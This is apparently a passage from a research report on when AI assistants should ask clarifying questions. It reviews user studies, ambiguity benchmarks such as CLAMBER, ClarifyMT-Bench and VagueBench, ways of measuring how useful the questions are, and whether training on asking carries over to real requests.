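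The same problem affects the comparison between the two kinds of fault. Paragraphs on the parts asked about always matched the user's choice, while the other paragraph matched only by chance. People may have checked those paragraphs less because the discussion made that part seem settled, or because the text suited them. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate these explanations.

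Prepared answers also fix the number of faults, whereas a real assistant should make fewer mistakes after asking. If the acceptance rates of 39% and 52% held in practice, people would accept fewer faulty answers overall as long as asking made such answers more than a quarter less common (39/52 is 0.75). Asking which San Jose the user means could easily reduce wrong destinations by that much, but it would not stop the assistant from breaking a separate requirement the user has already stated, such as landing before 6 p.m.

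Participants weren't spending their own money, and people may check more carefully when they are. But the planted faults were relatively easy to find. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement but only one found a factual error.

### Whether questions make people think

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a benefit in the effort that clarifying questions require of users. In June 2026, he said that Claude's questions were "forcing a person to engage their brain more and claim some agency back", according to Semafor's *Jack Clark* (2026). He added that future chatbots might withhold an answer until users contribute ideas, though Anthropic had no plans for this. Semafor doubted that users want more friction.

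Zheng and colleagues' results are evidence against Clark's view only about what happens after the answer arrives. Their participants may have thought harder beforehand, since each option listed a benefit and a drawback, but the experiment didn't measure this. Someone can think carefully about whether to install a lock themselves and later forget to check the delivery date.

Some research on search supports Clark. Zou and colleagues found that people explored the search results more after a good question and less after a poor one. But a search user still has to choose among the results, while a chat user receives a finished recommendation. Whether a question encourages or discourages thought may depend on whether the user still sees work to do after answering it.

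The content of the question also matters. Zheng and colleagues cite an experiment in which questions designed to make people reason about an AI's claims helped them recognize the flawed ones. "Does this lock arrive before your deadline?" is such a question, while "Will you install it yourself?" asks only for a preference. Clark's claim therefore seems plausible for questions that make people examine an answer, but there is little evidence that ordinary clarifying questions have this effect.

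### Reducing the costs

The most obvious remedy is to limit the number of questions. The product-search experiment supports a limit, since some people stopped from fatigue, but its average of 11 to 21 questions is far too many for booking a flight. Choosing better questions may be more effective than setting a fixed number. Zou and colleagues got the best results by hiding poor questions, and people in the image-generation study stopped after fewer questions when the assistant asked better ones. A limit also doesn't remove the less visible problems, because models lost information with only two messages and people checked less after only two questions.

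When a clarifying question offers options, people can reply with one click. Questions with two options got low effort ratings in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, which had no open questions for comparison. Zou and colleagues' good question about Bellevue listed several places, so it was useful whichever one the user wanted, while their middling question was mainly about Nebraska.

A stated default, such as "I'll search for flights to California unless you mean Costa Rica", lets most users carry on without replying. None of these user studies tested one in chat. The best evidence is indirect and comes from search pages, where users can ignore the question because results appear below it. The drawback is that the default may be wrong, and Laban and colleagues found that models tend to keep relying on their earlier guesses. If the user corrects the default, the assistant should therefore discard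 the work based on it and start again from the corrected request.

Rewriting the request can also protect the details in the user's replies. Laban and colleagues compared several ways of repeating the facts.

| How the model received the facts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| List of all the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
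| One at a time, repeating earlier pieces in each message | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One at a time, then all of them again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

*Average scores on four tasks, from Laban and colleagues.*

Repeating all the facts at the end of the conversation recovered about half of the loss, while giving them in a single message avoided nearly all of it. After the user replies "Costa Rica", the assistant could write "Book a flight to San José, Costa Rica, on Friday" and work from that instruction alone. Laban's team similarly advises users to have the model summarize their requests and then paste the summary into a new chat. A summary can leave something out, though, so the user should see it before the assistant buys anything.

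Restating the firm requirements beside the answer might help people find faults, but a plain list probably won't be enough. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people accepted many faulty answers even though the requirements were on screen beside the chat. It would be more useful to put each requirement next to what the answer provides, for example "Land before 6 p.m.: this flight lands at 7:40 p.m." Zheng and colleagues propose cues that show which requirements the assistant has checked, and prompts that ask users to compare an answer with their requirements, but they haven't tested either.

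They also suggest that the assistant check more thoroughly the parts it has asked about, because users are least likely to find faults there. This adds no work for the user, unlike prompts that make people stop and think. Earlier studies that Zheng and colleagues cite found that such prompts reduced overreliance on AI advice but that people liked them less. These prompts are therefore best kept for decisions that are hard to undo, such as buying a non-refundable ticket.

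## Checking whether the skill carries over to real requests

A model that asks good clarifying questions on a benchmark may have learned to recognize that benchmark's ambiguous requests rather than ambiguity in general. Ambiguity may also be rarer in real requests than in the benchmark, which would lower the share of the model's questions that are useful. To predict how an assistant will behave with users, a developer therefore has to look at how the test set was made and at more than one score.

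### How benchmarks create ambiguity

Researchers mostly build test sets by deleting a detail from a clear request, collecting several answers to a question people have really asked, or writing vague requests from scratch.

With deletion, the researchers know exactly what is missing, so a simulated user can supply it. But deletion often leaves a visible gap, as in the trivia questions from Kuhn and colleagues. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) reproduces a sample question from their prompt about the first woman to fly solo across "this ocean", with no ocean named. A model can learn to spot such gaps without learning anything about requests that look complete.

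Other gaps are less obvious. To build *ODUTQA-MDC* (2026), a set of questions about data tables, researchers had a language model reword questions without using the column names that would have made the vague questions clear. A model could learn to ask for clarification whenever a question lacks a column name. Of the 25,105 questions, 5,095 are complete, so a model that always asked would make the right choice about 80% of the time.

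A deleted detail may also be unnecessary. *LHAW* warns that removing too much can create a new, valid task. For example, "Show me the cheapest flights to San Jose on Friday" could become "Show me the cheapest flights", which an assistant can answer from a list of current deals. *LHAW* therefore has agents attempt each shortened task, and counts the deletion as critical if they always fail and harmless if they always succeed. Without this step, a test can penalize a model for sensibly not asking. In AskBench, from Zhao and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 57% of the incomplete questions correctly, although it obtained every missing fact in only 12% of the conversations in which it gave an answer. Either many of the deleted facts weren't needed, or the model guessed well or remembered the original questions.

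Collecting several answers to real questions, as AmbigQA does, keeps the wording natural. However, *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* (2022), a study of questions about pictures, reports that once annotators have settled on one interpretation, they find it increasingly hard to see any other. Annotators therefore label many ambiguous questions as clear, although they are usually right when they label a question ambiguous.

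Two studies have estimated how many questions in ordinary test sets are ambiguous. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) used a language model as a classifier and judged about 16% of the questions in TriviaQA and over 50% of those in FRAMES to be underspecified. *A²Search* (2025) looked for alternative answers with enough supporting evidence, and found them for 7.0% of the questions in TriviaQA and 19.7% of those in MuSiQue. The TriviaQA estimates differ by about a factor of two, so they depend heavily on the definition. A model that asks for clarification on one of these questions may be right to do so, but a benchmark would count it as over-asking.

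Writing requests from scratch lets researchers cover any type of ambiguity. But the ambiguous and clear requests may then come from different sources, so a model could tell them apart by style or topic.

Some evidence suggests that models learn such shortcuts. *Unsupervised Question Clarity Prediction Through Retrieved Item Coherency* (2022) tested classifiers trained on ClariQ, a set of search queries, on AmbigQA questions with one, two, three, or four or more answers. A classifier that recognized ambiguity would flag questions more often as the number of answers rose. Methods that needed no labelled examples showed this pattern, but the trained classifiers did not. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) describes the same problem in natural language inference, where classifiers can often predict whether a second sentence follows from a first without reading the first.

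A developer can look for shortcuts by training a very simple classifier on features such as length and pronouns. If the classifier can separate the ambiguous requests from the clear ones, a larger model could be relying on the same features. The developer can also supply the missing detail earlier in the conversation and leave the request unchanged. If the user has already said they are visiting their sister in Costa Rica on Friday, a model that still asks "Which San Jose?" is reacting only to the wording of the request.

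### What to measure

The two basic measures are the ask rate on ambiguous requests and the ask rate on clear ones. Suppose an assistant receives 100 ambiguous and 900 clear requests, and asks about 80% of the ambiguous ones and 10% of the clear ones. It asks 80 + 90 = 170 questions, and 90 of them are needless. If r is the share of requests that are ambiguous, a the ask rate on those, and c the ask rate on clear ones, then

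share of questions that are useful = ra / (ra + (1 − r)c)

The same assistant can look very different depending on r.

| Ambiguous requests in 1,000 | Useful questions | Needless questions | Share useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% |

A benchmark in which half the requests are ambiguous would give the result in the first row, while users might experience the second or third. If one request in ten is ambiguous, this assistant would have to ask about fewer than 9% of clear requests for at least half of its questions to be useful.

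Wrong labels affect these figures too. If 5% of the 900 "clear" requests are really ambiguous, and the assistant asks about 80% of those 45, then 36 of its 90 "needless" questions were justified. It is worth having someone read a sample of the supposedly needless questions before training the model to stop asking them.

Ask rates don't show whether the questions helped, so the evaluator also needs to measure how often the assistant succeeds after the user answers. Suppose that guessing would satisfy 70 of the 100 users with ambiguous requests, and that the assistant succeeds 95% of the time after asking. If it asks 80 of these users, it satisfies 76 of them and 14 of the other 20. That makes 90 in total, compared with 70 if it never asked. It asked 170 questions overall to gain those 20 successes, or 8.5 questions per additional success.

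Asking 8.5 questions per additional success is worthwhile only when the stakes are high enough. In the earlier flight example, a right booking scored 30 points more than a wrong non-refundable one and each question subtracted 1 point, so the questions would be worth asking. For the changeable ticket, the difference was only 2 points, so the same assistant would do more harm than good.

The number of clear requests in the test also matters. If Zhao and colleagues' trained model asked about three of only eight clear tasks, as their figures suggest, its true ask rate could be from about 9% to 76%. With 900 clear requests, a measured rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about 2 points.

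### Sorting ambiguity into types

*CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) is a test of about 12,000 queries in eight categories, and the way each category was built affects what its scores mean. The category for unfamiliar things uses questions about invented entities. For words with several meanings, GPT-4 wrote both the ambiguous and the clear queries. Another category relies on pronouns that could refer to more than one person. The last four cover missing information about who, when, where or what, with queries drawn mostly from AmbigQA and a set of instructions.

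These last four categories share one pool of clear queries because Zhang, Qin and colleagues found it hard to write clear queries for each category. A request for gift ideas for someone's mother, for example, has no matching clear version with details of what she likes. A model could therefore score well by learning that gift requests tend to be ambiguous.

The five models tested, ChatGPT and four smaller open models, are now outdated. Their average accuracy was between 46% and 54%, about what guessing would give on a balanced set, and the smaller models called most queries ambiguous. ChatGPT did best. On the missing-information categories, its accuracy was 63% to 69% when the prompt included examples, below the 80% that a model would have scored by calling every query clear. Each of those categories had 200 ambiguous and 800 clear queries in the test.

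People also judged whether each model's clarifying questions would help. They judged that ChatGPT's would about half the time. When ChatGPT failed on the categories with missing information, it had usually asked about the wrong aspect of the request.

### Users who give bad answers

While CLAMBER tests a single message, *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests what a model does after the user has replied to a clarifying question. Its 1,020 ambiguous queries, each paired with a clarifying question, come partly from prompting language models and partly from older sets such as CLAMBER. Simulated users reply in one of six ways. They answer precisely, answer vaguely, go off topic, contradict themselves, state something false or refuse to answer. The model should answer after a precise reply or a refusal, and ask again after the other four.

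| Model | Precise reply | Vague reply | Contradictory reply | Refusal | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.4 | 85.1 | 88.7 | 39.0 | 77.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 35.6 | 74.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7 | 95.5 | 97.4 | 14.5 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.2 | 81.9 | 82.0 | 40.7 | 72.1 |
| o3 | 55.9 | 73.3 | 68.1 | 56.5 | 64.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96.6 | 36.5 | 42.4 | 72.9 | 57.9 |
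| Always ask again | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 66.7 |

*Percentage of right decisions, from Luo and colleagues. The last row is calculated from the design of the test.*

Luo and colleagues conclude that models consistently ask too little. This is true of Qwen2.5 7B, but Gemini asked again after 85% of refusals and Claude after 64%, and asking again after a user has refused is plainly a mistake. Two of the six models in the table did worse than a rule that always asks again. Some of the extra questions after precise replies may be reasonable, since a user who has given a budget for a laptop may still need to say what it is for. The researchers didn't mark which details each request required.

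They also report that models get worse as the conversation goes on, but the scoring may partly explain this. Qwen2.5 7B made the right choice on 87.4% of first turns and 57.9% of second turns, and the table of results by turn lists the product of the two, 50.6%, as its second-turn score. The other models fit the same pattern, so a conversation seems to have counted as right only if every decision so far was right. Such a score tends to fall with each turn even if the model's decisions are as good as before.

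ClarifyAgent, the method that Luo and colleagues propose, splits the decision among several model calls and raised the average to about 88% for two small models. One call classifies the user as one of the six types used to generate the test. Real users won't always fit one of these types, so the gain may be smaller in practice. Every opening request in the benchmark is ambiguous, so it doesn't test whether a model asks questions when a request is clear.

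### Real requests made vague

*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) started from over 100,000 queries to a commercial assistant. The researchers kept the 5% that were complete enough to work with and made two vaguer versions of each. For example, a request to summarize an article in five bullet points on its economic implications first loses the word "summarize" and then the details, leaving only "Help me work on this article". The resulting test, VagueBench, has 250 complete queries, each with its two vaguer versions.

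VagueBench is closer to real use than trivia questions, but its filters removed queries that depended on earlier context or had too little detail, and so probably removed many genuinely vague requests too. It therefore consists of unusually complete requests that a language model has made vague.

| Model or method | Goal blurred | Goal blurred and details removed | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% | – |
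| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% | – |
| GPT-oss-120B | 2.0% | 3.6% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8% | 1.2% | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2% | 1.6% | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, told to ask | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, UoT | 58.8% | 62.4% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, imitation | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, DialogGRPO | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

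*Share of queries on which each model asked a question, from Zhang, Bao and colleagues. UoT plans questions with extra computation at the time of use.*

The instruction to ask made the model more willing to ask but no better at telling when to, although the researchers say it reveals an ability that was already there. With the instruction, the model asked about complete queries slightly more often than about queries with a blurred goal. Training did improve its ability to tell when to ask. If one query in ten were vague, about two thirds of the DialogGRPO model's questions would be useful, compared with about a tenth after the instruction.

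DialogGRPO prepares its training data in advance. A separate language model that can see the hidden details proposes several questions at each point in a conversation, and a simulated user answers them. Each question earns credit for the details it recovers and for how well the conversation can turn out from there. Training then imitates all the questions, weighting each one by

e^(advantage / β)

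where the advantage is how far the question's score lies above the average for that point, in standard deviations. If β is 1, a question one standard deviation above average counts 2.7 times as much as an average one, and a question one standard deviation below counts about a third as much.

The final answers also improved. On a 0-to-1 scale that penalizes omissions and unsupported assumptions, the score rose by 0.15 when the goal was blurred (from 0.49 to 0.64) and by 0.29 when details were missing too (from 0.38 to 0.67). But it also rose by 0.16 on complete queries (from 0.58 to 0.74), where the model rarely asked anything, so much of the improvement seems to come from learning to write answers that cover every detail. The gain was clearly larger only on the vaguest queries.

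Another of the paper's measures, the number of hidden details recovered per turn, is easy to misread because it counts only conversations in which the model asked a question. On the vaguest queries, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.80, as high as the model trained by imitation, but it asked questions on only nine of the 250 queries (3.6%).

Two graduate students judged whether 100 of the vague queries needed a clarifying question, and both said yes to at least 96% of those in each version. But they could also see the complete query, which made the missing information obvious. A stricter check would show the vague queries without their complete versions, mixed in with queries that were already complete.

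### Does the training transfer?

Zhang, Bao and colleagues also tested their trained models on AmbigQA, which neither had seen in training. The share of ambiguous questions that the models asked about rose from 1.1% to 16.3% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 1.1% to 34.4% for Gemma3-27B. These increases are large, but a model that asks about nine in ten vague requests on VagueBench still misses most of the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA. One would expect this if the model had learned to detect missing goals and details, because most AmbigQA questions look complete.

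The reported scores also imply that about 68% of the Qwen model's questions and 64% of the Gemma model's were about ambiguous items. More than half of the items are ambiguous, so a model that chose which items to ask about at random would have got over 50%.

On MultiWOZ, a set of bookings and similar errands, training raised the Qwen model's success rate from 11.4% to 24.7% and the Gemma model's from 15.1% to 17.8%. GPT-5.4 reached 39.9% without this training. In these tasks, the model has to complete the booking as well as ask questions.

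Training on narrower tasks carried over less. CollabLLM, trained on document editing, coding and mathematics, asked clarifying questions about only 3% to 4% of vague queries on VagueBench, compared with about 1% for the model it started from. AskToAct, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to clarify requests before using software tools, answered 20% of AskBench's incomplete questions correctly, while Qwen2.5 7B, which had no training in asking, answered 33% correctly.

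Unwanted behavior can transfer too. Zhao and colleagues trained one model to correct false claims, and it asked needless follow-up questions in 14% of conversations about missing facts and 35% of those about school mathematics. Their model trained on missing facts did so in 3% and 10%, respectively.

Medicine is a harder test, because the model has to choose questions that a patient can answer and then reason from the replies. In MediQ, the model starts with little more than the patient's age, sex and main complaint. MediQ reported in 2024 that prompting models to ask questions made their clinical reasoning worse. Letting a model judge its own confidence before deciding whether to ask helped, but models still did worse than when they had the full record. Hartmann and colleagues found that training on 20 Questions barely helped on MediQ. Developers of a medical assistant should therefore compare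 the accuracy of its diagnoses with and without questions, because an assistant that asks often could still be less accurate.

Telling a model to ask questions can improve its accuracy. On AskBench, which mixes medicine with mathematics, science and general reasoning, Qwen2.5 7B answered 49% of problems correctly with a prompt called FATA, which has the model write a set of questions first, and 33% without it. On the school mathematics problems, it scored 32% with or without the prompt.

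### What real conversations show

Logs of real conversations avoid artificial wording but don't record what the user meant, so researchers have to infer it from what the user did next. Shaikh and colleagues (2025) counted the corrections described earlier and also found that users reworded an earlier message in 5% of turns. In WildChat, where they could follow individual users, users restarted a request from the previous half hour in 10.7% of sessions. Studies of single conversations miss these restarts.

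Estimates of how often clarification is needed vary widely. In the same study, the probability of a correction or similar repair at the start of a conversation was 12% in WildChat and 8% in Bing Chat. Zhang, Bao and colleagues report that over half of 5,000 real queries lacked critical information, and that models asked about fewer than 11% of these. The two figures measure different things. Users sometimes correct a model's mistake on a clear request, and they don't correct a reply when the model guesses right. A request can also lack details that the user doesn't care about. By the earlier formula, an assistant that asks about 80% of ambiguous requests and 10% of clear ones would ask mostly useful questions if half of requests were ambiguous, but more needless questions than useful ones if only a tenth were.

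Early misunderstandings may also lead to later ones. In the logs, when users corrected or reworded something, they did so again on their next turn about 30% of the time. Some of these users may have had harder requests, so this doesn't prove that one misunderstanding causes the next.

RIFTS, the test set built from these logs, has 1,740 opening messages grouped by what the user was likely to do next. Depending on the group, the model should ask a follow-up question, ask for clarification or just answer. Ordinary models averaged 23%. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed but only 2% of the time otherwise, so the overall score mainly reflects that they don't ask.

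A small Llama model reached 54% when a second model, the forecaster, supplied the kind of question to ask. But this result is limited by the forecaster's role in building the test. Over all conversations, the forecaster predicted the user's next move only slightly better than chance (an AUROC of 0.61). To build RIFTS, Shaikh and colleagues kept messages for which its prediction was correct and highly confident. They trained separate forecasters for building the test and for helping the model, which prevents direct leakage, but the test still uses messages for which the next move is easy for such a forecaster to predict.

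Some of the labels are also debatable. RIFTS labels "What causes tailbone pain?" as needing a clarifying question, but many people would rather have a list of common causes. A developer with access to logs could instead run a randomized trial in which the assistant asks some users clarifying questions and answers others directly, then compare how often users in each group correct the assistant, start over or complete their tasks.

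### Readings the model never considers

Suppose a model knows that there is a San José in Costa Rica, but never produces that reading when someone asks for a flight to San Jose. The entropy of its readings is zero, so it books without asking, just as it would if it had never heard of the city. Lowering the cut-off or raising the penalty for mistakes wouldn't change this, because the model gives the other city no probability.

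Methods that rely on the model's own samples can't find a reading of the request that the model never produces. They can find a rare one with enough samples. If a reading appears in 1% of samples, the chance of seeing it at least once in n samples is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for ten samples and 63% for a hundred. Simulating the user's reply has the same limit when the same model simulates the user. Asking the model directly whether the request is ambiguous is unlikely to solve this either, since Su and Cardie found that many models call too many clear questions ambiguous.

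If the model misses an interpretation, it has to come from another source, such as the retrieved documents that *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* relies on. A different model might supply it, unless both were trained on text that rarely mentions it. Several human annotators can also help because one may notice an interpretation that another misses, although people also get stuck on their first interpretation.

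A live assistant can also show the user what it is about to do. For example, "San Jose, California (SJC), Friday 9:40 a.m. Confirm?" lets a traveller bound for San José, Costa Rica, catch the mistake even though the model was certain. The assistant should decide whether to ask for confirmation based on the stakes rather than its uncertainty, since it has no uncertainty in these cases. Afterwards, developers can use corrections and restarts in the logs to find which interpretations the model keeps missing.

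Fact-checking a report won't show whether it addresses the right question. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) gave vaguer versions of users' queries to agents that search for sources and write research reports. The reports then covered less of what the users needed, but there was no sign that their cited claims became less accurate.

The same study comes close to testing whether an agent fails to notice a possible reading of a request. It separates runs where the agent asks, states an assumption, or is "unaware" and carries on without recognizing that anything is missing. But an agent that mentions no alternative may have considered one and dismissed it. CLAMBER, ClarifyMT-Bench and VagueBench can't distinguish these cases either, because they score whether the model asks but don't check whether it could have listed the intended reading.

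A direct test would start with requests whose intended meaning is known. Researchers would have the model list possible meanings for each request many times, and keep the requests for which the intended meaning never appears. They would then give the model that meaning and check whether it recognizes it, to distinguish meanings the model overlooked from facts it never learned. Finally, they would measure how often the model asks about the overlooked cases, how certain it seems, and whether a search or a second model finds the missing meaning.
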